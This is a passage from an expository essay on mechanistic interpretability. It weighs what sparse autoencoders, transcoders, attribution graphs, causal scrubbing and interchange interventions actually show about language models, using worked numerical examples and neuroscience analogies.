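The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. The list z contains the feature activations. It is much longer than x, but nearly all of its entries are zero. The reconstruction is x̂. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

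loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to λ times the sum of the feature activations. Suppose λ is 0.1. An encoding with a squared error of 0.25 and activations that add up to 3.5 has a loss of 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60. Another encoding uses more features, which reduces the squared error to 0.05 but raises the sum of the activations to 6, so its loss is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65. Training minimizes the loss, so it favors the first encoding even though it is less accurate.

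This penalty also shrinks every active feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the largest features for each token and setting the rest to zero.

To insert an autoencoder, an experimenter runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation x with the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂, and lets the later layers continue. This is a rather weak substitution, because the autoencoder only has to reproduce its own input. The identity function would do that perfectly, and only the sparsity requirement keeps the autoencoder from learning it. Sparsity doesn't guarantee informative features, however. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could give every activation its own feature and reveal nothing about the activations' structure. At best, a successful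 insertion shows only that the features contain what the later layers need, because the original model has already computed the activation.

A transcoder takes over some of that work. It reads an MLP layer's input and has to predict the layer's output, so its loss is

loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where T(x) is the transcoder's output. When an experimenter inserts it, the MLP no longer contributes, and T(x) goes into the residual stream instead. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024 because autoencoder features were awkward for tracing circuits. Such a feature is typically a mixture of a great many neurons, and working out how it affects the next feature means accounting for all of them.

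### Why 95% can be a poor score

A language model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers often judge a substitute by how much of the loss it recovers:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) ÷ (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the intact model, L_replaced is the loss with the substitute in place, and L_ablated is the loss when the experimenters set the activations to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.25 and 7.0, the substitute recovers (7.0 − 2.25) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss.

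This score overstates the quality of the substitute because the baseline zeroes the residual stream. That erases everything the earlier layers have computed, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. If a gentler ablation raised the loss only to 3.0, the same substitute would score 75%.

Gao and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both figures can be true because reducing the loss even slightly late in training takes a great deal of compute.

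Errors also accumulate when researchers replace many layers. Suppose each of twenty replacements preserves the model's output 97% of the time. If their errors are independent, all twenty together preserve it 0.97²⁰ = 54% of the time. The real figure could be worse, because earlier replacements distort the inputs to later ones, which were not trained on distorted inputs. Excellent results for one layer can therefore be weak evidence about a whole model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), for example, reports transcoders that replaced one weight matrix in the middle of a small language model and raised its loss by only 0.001 to 0.002.

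### Replacing every MLP at once

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic replaced all the MLPs in a language model together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer n, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

a(n) = JumpReLU(W(n) x(n))

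ŷ(n) = Σ D(m→n) a(m), summed over every layer m up to n

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and D(m→n) contains the weights with which features in layer m write to layer n. The loss adds up the squared errors in all layers and a penalty for each feature:

loss = Σ ‖y(n) − ŷ(n)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c dᵢ aᵢ)

Here y(n) is the true MLP output, dᵢ is the overall size of feature i's output weights, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features.

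The team trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude Haiku 3.5. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

Replacing each MLP's output with its reconstruction gives a replacement model, in which the attention layers still run as usual. In the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set contained only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so easy predictions did not inflate the score. The research model has 17 MLPs, so a 50% match is about what one would expect if each replacement preserved the output 96% of the time and the errors were independent.

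This is a demanding test by the standards of the brain experiments, because the original MLPs contribute nothing and the substitute computes its outputs live on new text. A 50% match is impressive engineering, but it is far too low to treat the substitute as the same model.

### What the exact match concedes

Ameisen and colleagues build a second version, the local replacement model, to explain the original model's answer to a particular prompt. They run the original on the prompt and copy its attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors. They add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction. The local model's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly.

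The match is exact because the error term is defined as the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction. If an MLP outputs 5 and the reconstruction is 4.2, the error term is 0.8 and the total is 5. A transcoder that always output zero would have an error term of 5 and match just as well, so the exact match is no evidence that the transcoder is any good. A better measure is how much of the model's computation is left to the error terms, which could include the computation behind rare behaviours.

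The error terms also come from the original MLPs, so the local model can't run on a new prompt until the original model has processed it. Similarly, a startle chip built this way would need the living PnC to correct every output.

Copying the attention patterns also leaves unexplained why the model attends where it does. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the analysis traced its answer, "B", to features that respond to the letter B in the prompt. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step influenced the answer through the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their analysis "essentially useless".

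An attribution graph shows how the input tokens, features and error terms influence one another and the output. Two scores calculated from the graph measure the role of the error terms. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error terms, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through any error term. In a chain of four steps where error terms supply 10% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

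For one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With ordinary transcoders, one per layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer transcoder's replacement score was probably higher mostly because its paths were shorter. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

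Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but they improve understanding only if the original model also computes its output that way. For an analogy that ended with "Copenhagen", the ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into the first of those layers. If the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer in the original model, the shorter graph does not show this. Training may encourage such shortcuts, because one feature that writes to ten layers can incur a smaller penalty than a chain of ten features.

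### Checking the graph on the original model

Because the local model could match the original while working differently, Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions by changing features in the original. One test used the sum 36 + 59, which Haiku normally answers correctly as 95. The graph showed one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The size pathways had kept the answer in the nineties, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91.

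Across 20 prompts, they compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in exactly the right order. They also disturbed the local model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in fairly similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

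These checks are good evidence that the broad pathways exist, but they don't confirm the graphs in detail. The method almost guarantees that a feature's direct effects will appear, so only the indirect effects really test the graph. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the intervention worked best.

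### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers use transcoders to find readable parts in a network that nobody designed to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models at OpenAI to have simple circuits from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

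The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. One circuit, with 12 components and 9 connections, closes a string with a single or double quote to match the opening one. One neuron detects the opening quote, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

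Understanding a second circuit let the researchers predict one of the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list is nested inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model use too few closing brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Someone with a perfect copy of the network but no explanation of it could have found the mistake only by trial and error.

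Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, so they are unlikely to replace the leading models. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models to imitate an existing dense one. They placed small trained converters, called bridges, before every attention and MLP layer to translate activations between the two models. Part of the training used hybrids, in which one model runs the earlier layers and the other runs the rest. The hybrids were trained to match the dense model's predictions. They resemble the lobster's hybrid circuits. A working hybrid is weak evidence that the two models share a mechanism, because the training directly optimized for hybrids that work.

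Editing the sparse model is a better test. The researchers changed the channel that represents the quote type and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit made it more likely to end a line of code with a colon, though the effect was weaker. Both edits involved models with only four layers, and the researchers call their work on bridges preliminary.

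*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used an automated method to describe individual weights. The method found interpretable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the most important nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones. Most of the important weights in the sparse models remained unexplained.

### Results from 2026

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report some of the best graph scores, averaged over 100 prompts, in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They trained cross-layer transcoders, each with about 1.2 million features, on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Their new method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers, instead of ten in every layer. As training progressed, more of the kept features came from the middle layers, which were hardest to reconstruct.

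| Which features stay active | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those above a learned threshold | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The ten strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The 360 strongest in all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best method, about 38% of the influence on the output passes through at least one error term. The threshold method has the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths to the output that avoid the error terms. A method can therefore score higher by making the explanation more complicated.

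Replacements that run without error terms have done well in some settings. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model that chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, but on a narrow set of prompts from one kind of task. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator at once. The new images kept the original composition, object placement and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Many small errors of this kind can do less harm to an image than to text, where one wrong token can change the rest of an answer.

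*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) trained sparse replacements for a chess model's attention layers as well as its MLPs. Each replacement explained more than 60% of the variance in the output of the layer it imitated. That leaves a lot unexplained in the worst layers, but replacing the attention layers is progress over reusing the original ones.

The result least favourable to transcoders comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). They kept only a few dozen of the most active original neurons in each MLP and trained a simple linear correction to the output. The resulting models reconstructed MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but their predictions were closer to the original model's. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained to match the original model's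 predictions and standard transcoders are not. Without the correction, the neurons did worse, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. Still, the result suggests that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer from different random starting points. Each transcoder had 1 million features, but only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. Nearly half of these matched features closely resembled single neurons in the original model. Looser matching would find more agreement, but this is another case of degeneracy, as in the lobster circuits, because two substitutes can do similar work with mostly different parts. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a feature they find in one substitute is part of the original model.

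Transcoders pick out some things that neurons miss. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never did.

### Can anyone understand millions of features?

A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in Haiku's substitute would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. That doesn't include the connections between features. In this sense nobody understands the whole substitute, and its accuracy does not measure anyone's understanding.

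Explaining one answer requires far fewer features because most are inactive on any given prompt, but a simplified attribution graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues make these graphs readable by grouping similar features by hand, which they admit is subjective and probably loses information.

The labels on the features can be wrong too. Although addition is unusually easy to check, the team at first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was specific to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They also looked for a feature that was active whenever Haiku was about to write "during", but each candidate was active on only some of the twelve prompts they used.

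A system can have many parts and still be understandable. A computer engineer can understand the 6502 without remembering what each of its thousands of transistors does, because the transistors form adders and registers that the engineer can think about as units. Transcoders provide a better list of parts than raw neurons do in some respects, but they don't yet group those parts into larger units. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that features may need to form a hierarchy, so that a reader can choose how much detail to see.

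In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that someone understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The bracket circuit meets this standard for one small task, and the work on Haiku partly meets it for some pathways on some prompts. AI systems could perhaps interpret the remaining features and make predictions from them, but people would then have to decide whether to trust an explanation that none of them had fully checked. Gao and colleagues raise the more pessimistic possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

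## Testing a proposed circuit by swapping activations

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by swapping activations, which doesn't require training a substitute such as a transcoder. They state what information each part of the network is supposed to carry, copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

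### A swap in an adding network

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher thinks it first computes a + b, stores the sum in a particular group of neurons, and then adds c. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and on 4, 5 and 7, which gives 16. She then repeats the run on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrites the chosen neurons with their activations from the run on 4, 5 and 7. This swap is called an interchange intervention. If she is right, the stored sum is now 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the network should answer 12.

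Other answers would point to other explanations:

- An answer of 6 suggests that the network doesn't use these neurons for the sum.
- An answer of 9 suggests that they carry only a, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.
- An answer of 13 suggests that they carry b + c, since 1 + 12 = 13.
- An answer of 16 suggests that they already carry the whole sum.

Ablating the neurons would show only that the answer gets worse. The swap tests a more specific prediction, but a wrong explanation could still pass. If the neurons carried a and b separately and a later layer added all three numbers, the answer would also be 12. The researcher would have to swap smaller groups of neurons to tell the two explanations apart.

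She would repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Such tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a foundation for interpretability. The theory requires a mapping that translates the network's activations into the variables of a simpler algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In practice, researchers test only values that the network produces on real inputs.

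*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns a separate set of neurons to each variable. Researchers also need a candidate algorithm to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that they can miss the network's real structure if they test the wrong candidates.

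### Scrubbing a bracket checker

Interchange interventions usually test for expected changes in the output, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether the output is preserved when it should be. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, turns a hypothesis into a set of swaps that should not affect the output if the hypothesis is right. If some neurons matter only because they carry a + b, replacing their activations on 2, 7 and 1 with those on 4, 5 and 7 should leave the output unchanged, because a + b is 9 in both cases. If the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, its activations can come from any input. The method makes all these swaps together, choosing the inputs at random, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

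The researchers tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. One way to decide is to read the string from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. The string is balanced if the total ends at zero and never drops below zero. For example, "())(()" ends at zero but drops to −1 on the way, so it is unbalanced.

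The researchers thought that two attention heads checked whether the total ended at zero and a third checked whether it ever dropped below zero. To scrub the network on a balanced string, they replaced the two counting heads' outputs with those from random strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They replaced the third head's output with one from a random string whose total never dropped below zero, and took everything else from another random string. If the hypothesis was right, the network would still answer "balanced".

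| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads check the final total, one checks for drops | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how all three heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (answers shuffled among strings) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

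The percentages of loss recovered make the hypotheses look better than they are. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, which counts as 87% recovered on this scale. The simplest hypothesis does barely better than this program, and the most detailed one does much worse. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the network is extremely confident and confident mistakes add heavily to this kind of loss. Even the most detailed hypothesis is more accurate than always answering "unbalanced", which would be right 74% of the time.

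The 88% score also didn't reveal that the simplest hypothesis was wrong about the two counting heads, which respond to the first bracket as well as to the total. The researchers knew this from earlier work on the network. Scrubbing penalizes a wrong hypothesis less when the feature it specifies is closely correlated with the one the network uses.

Specific claims therefore need their own controls. The claim that the two counting heads rely on a particular first-layer head scored 88%. When the researchers instead gave the counting heads that first-layer head's output from a random string, the score was still 84%, so the claim accounted for only four of the 88 points.

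### Moving a value or replacing the part that computes it

In a swap, the original network still does all the computing. The adding network computed 4 + 5, and the researcher only moved the result. She could pass the test without knowing how the network adds, much as Lazebnik's biologists could fix a radio by replacing a burnt part with another of the same kind. To replace the circuit, she would have to compute 9 with her own program, convert it into activations that the later layers can use, and insert them in place of the original neurons' output.

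The bracket researchers partly replaced the first-layer head's output with a formula based on the proportion of opening brackets. For the part of the output the formula missed, they used values from random strings. The score stayed at 88%. This is encouraging, but the head accounted for so little of the score that even a poor formula could not have lowered it much.

Swapping has some advantages over replacement. Each value is realistic because it comes from the network, although real inputs might never produce that combination of values. Researchers can also test parts of a network that nobody has a substitute for. The experiment that sent one rat's hippocampal pattern to another rat was closer to a swap than to a replacement. It would have been an interchange intervention if the researchers had sent the pattern for the wrong lever.

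### Scores that depend on the ablation

For language models, a proposed circuit is often just a list of the attention heads, MLPs and connections that matter for a task. Researchers test it by ablating everything else. The best-known example is a circuit in the small model GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to". The model should prefer "Ann" to "Tom", and the usual score is

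faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's preference for the right name ÷ full model's preference)

The team that found the circuit reported a faithfulness of 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much this figure depends on the method. The first team had replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences. The median score rose well above 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components. It generally fell when they used activations from one other sentence instead of an average, or ablated at every word instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Some scores were below 0%, meaning that the ablated model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

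The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 2 on both. Averaging the preferences gives (2 + 2) ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%, while averaging the two percentages gives (50% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 125%. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some individual sentences, so a good average can result from large errors that cancel.

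Other circuits have the same problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness of 0.07 for one circuit and 3.48 for another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adding more features moved the scores towards 1, but not steadily.

Some of this variation arises because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that engineers had compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit must include it, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, so under that test the circuit can omit it. An earlier study had searched for circuits using swaps but graded the results against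 the circuit that is correct under zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for searching and grading, and searched over connections, all three automatic search methods found the correct circuit.

Similarly, zeroing activations in GPT-2 tests how the model knows that a name should come next, while replacing them with averages from similar sentences tests how it chooses the name. Researchers can deal with this difference by stating which question they are asking. Stating the question doesn't help with the order of averaging, though, which has nothing to do with how the model works.

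### Circuits that fail stricter tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to replace a single faithfulness score with three pass-or-fail tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the examples.
- **Independence:** With the circuit removed, the remaining performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
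- **Minimality:** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one that the researchers have added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
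| Choosing the right name (GPT-2) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. If a circuit scored 3.9 on every sentence and the full model scored 4.0, the circuit would fail because it always scored lower, even though it recovered 97.5% of the model's performance. The failures on minimality are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

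Both GPT-2 circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. So the proposed circuits do include parts of the model that are important to the task, but their boundaries are not exactly right.

### 45,543 readings of one small network

More than one circuit could pass all these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed from simpler operations in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

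Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits within the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to look for each in the network. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so perfect accuracy on swaps did not show which algorithm the network used or where.

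The XOR network may exaggerate the problem. It has only four possible inputs apart from a little noise, so each test does little to constrain the explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

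The lobster's stomach circuit has a related problem, because many sets of conductances produce the same rhythm. But those alternatives are different circuits, and a biologist could in principle measure which one an animal has. Méloux and colleagues had already measured everything in their network, and the ambiguity was in how to describe it. When they kept only the simplest descriptions in their experiments, more than one remained.

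They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is useful for prediction and control. This is reasonable when two explanations make the same predictions about everything a user cares about, but less reassuring if they agree only on the tested inputs.

### A mapping that does the work itself

The examples so far have assumed that each variable has its own neurons, but real networks often spread a variable over many. Suppose a network stores two quantities, s and t, by setting one neuron to s + t and another to s − t. With s = 3 and t = 1, the activations are 4 and 2. With s = 9 and t = 5, they are 14 and 4. Copying either neuron's activation from the second case into the first would change both s and t. A researcher who knows the encoding can instead change s to 9 and leave t at 1 by setting the neurons to 10 and 8.

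A popular method called distributed alignment search learns such codes automatically. It usually allows only linear mappings, which amount to choosing new axes for the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, a perfect mapping exists between almost any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs.

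The proof's most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. Real networks seem to satisfy both fairly well.

The adding network shows how the proof works. Its activations on 4, 5 and 7 are unique to that input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore recode them so that every part of the code identifies the whole input. The part labelled "a + b" then contains enough information to work out a + b, or anything else about the input.

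Now the researcher puts this part into the run on 1, 2 and 3. No ordinary run produces the resulting combination of codes, so nothing yet determines which activations it should stand for. The mapping can therefore decode 4 and 5 from one part of the code and 3 from the other, and assign activations that make the later layers output 12. If the hypothesis were a + (b + c) instead, another mapping could assign activations that give 13. Both hypotheses would pass every swap, because the mapping itself computes the sum. Enough unused activations are always available, because the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the possible activations form a larger infinity.

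Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be found in practice by training some on the name-choosing task, using language models from the Pythia family. With flexible mappings, the swaps reached nearly 100% accuracy even in models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing about language, so the mappings themselves had evidently learned the task.

Flexible mappings did not always succeed. One algorithm for a simpler task stayed at about 50% accuracy, probably because the mapping was not powerful enough. In the name-choosing task, accuracy also fell sharply on names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, although we can't tell from the theorem which mappings will pass it.

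The usual reply is to restrict the mapping. In the Pythia experiments, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not justify it formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also from 2025, links the choice of mapping to the wider question of which changes to a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so.

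Allowing only linear mappings excludes some false explanations but not all of them, and it misses variables that a network stores non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the hypothesis. In one task, a mapping could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations were less prone to this than more flexible linear mappings, but they failed on tasks that needed the flexibility.

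It seems best to treat the mapping as part of the explanation, because a two-line algorithm is not a simple account of a network if relating the two takes a second network.

### From a successful swap to a mechanism

In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field's tools have developed faster than its rules for drawing conclusions from them. They proposed that researchers first ask how much a result depends on the measurement, and whether neurons, features or circuits are the right things to study. They said researchers should then establish whether the network uses the information they found, what each component does with it, how the components depend on one another, and what stays the same across tasks or training runs.

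Much of Hu and colleagues' argument concerns the difference between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to that region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbed other regions, so the effect was larger than the silenced region's own contribution. In language models, ablating an attention head can make it seem less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate. Hu and colleagues therefore want experimenters to predict, before they intervene, which later activations should change and which should not.

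Combining interventions can reveal how a circuit is organised. Before a planned movement, matching areas in the two halves of a mouse's brain hold preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each side can evidently restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

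These principles would prevent some bad inferences, but they are more like a list of good questions than a logic. They don't specify how complicated a mapping may be, or how faithful a circuit must be before researchers accept it. The advice to look for what stays the same is probably the most useful response to non-unique explanations. For the XOR network, it would mean claiming only what all 45,543 readings share, which may be little more than that the network computes XOR.

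## Whether substitution shows more than decoding

Decoding needs only recordings, so researchers can use it in many cases where they cannot replace a circuit. Much of what they say about the content of brains and AI models therefore comes from decoding. Substitution is usually the harder test to pass, but it doesn't show some things that decoding can.

### Two criteria and a three-bit circuit

Let r be a circuit's recorded activity and s a variable of interest, such as which lever a rat pressed. A decoder is a function g that guesses s from r. It succeeds if

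P(g(r) = s) is well above chance

on trials that the experimenters did not use to fit g.

For substitution, let f(x) be what the circuit sends out when it receives input x, and f̂(x) what the substitute sends out. B is the behaviour that the rest of the system produces in response. The substitute passes if

P(B(f̂(x)) = B(f(x))) ≥ 1 − ε

for inputs drawn from a distribution D, where ε is the error rate the tester will accept. The decoding criterion does not mention the rest of the system, and the substitution criterion does not mention any variable that the activity is supposed to represent.

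Suppose a circuit receives three bits, a, b and c, and has two output wires. One carries a XOR b, which is 1 when a and b differ. The other carries a copy of c that the rest of the system doesn't use. A decoder can recover c perfectly from the second wire, but replacing the copy with random bits doesn't change the system's behavior.

Decoding can also miss a variable that matters. If a and b are independent and each is 1 half the time, knowing a XOR b doesn't help to predict a. A decoder that reads both wires will predict a correctly only 50% of the time, even though flipping a changes the circuit's useful output every time.

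Suppose an engineer replaces the circuit with one that computes a OR b, which is 1 when at least one of the bits is 1.

| a | b | Original (XOR) | Substitute (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two disagree only when a and b are both 1. If that happens on 1% of inputs, they agree 99% of the time, and if it happens on a quarter of inputs, they agree 75% of the time. The substitute is the same in both tests, so its score is meaningless without a description of D. At 1%, a test of a hundred random inputs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing the bad case and giving the substitute a perfect score. An experimenter who chose the inputs deliberately could expose the error in one trial by setting both a and b to 1.

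A lookup table with the four correct answers would always agree with the original, but it doesn't state a rule. This hardly matters with four rows, because anyone can see the pattern. For a circuit that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 inputs are 1, the table would need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, while the rule still fits in one sentence. Gurushankar and Grover's definition of reverse engineering requires a description that is short as well as faithful, so a stored simulation of the whole system would not count. They measure the degree of understanding by how far someone can compress the description.

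A successful substitution is evidence of causal sufficiency, which decoding does not provide. If the original is out of action, the substitute's signals must be enough to produce the behaviour, at least on inputs from D. But an engineer could fit a network to the circuit's inputs and outputs and install it without ever learning that the system depends on whether two bits differ, whereas a decoder at least comes with a named variable. Neither method identifies the mechanism, since both would give the same results for any of the several ways to compute XOR. Interchange interventions combine some of the advantages of each, because the researcher names a variable, changes it and checks the behaviour.

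### Information that may go unused

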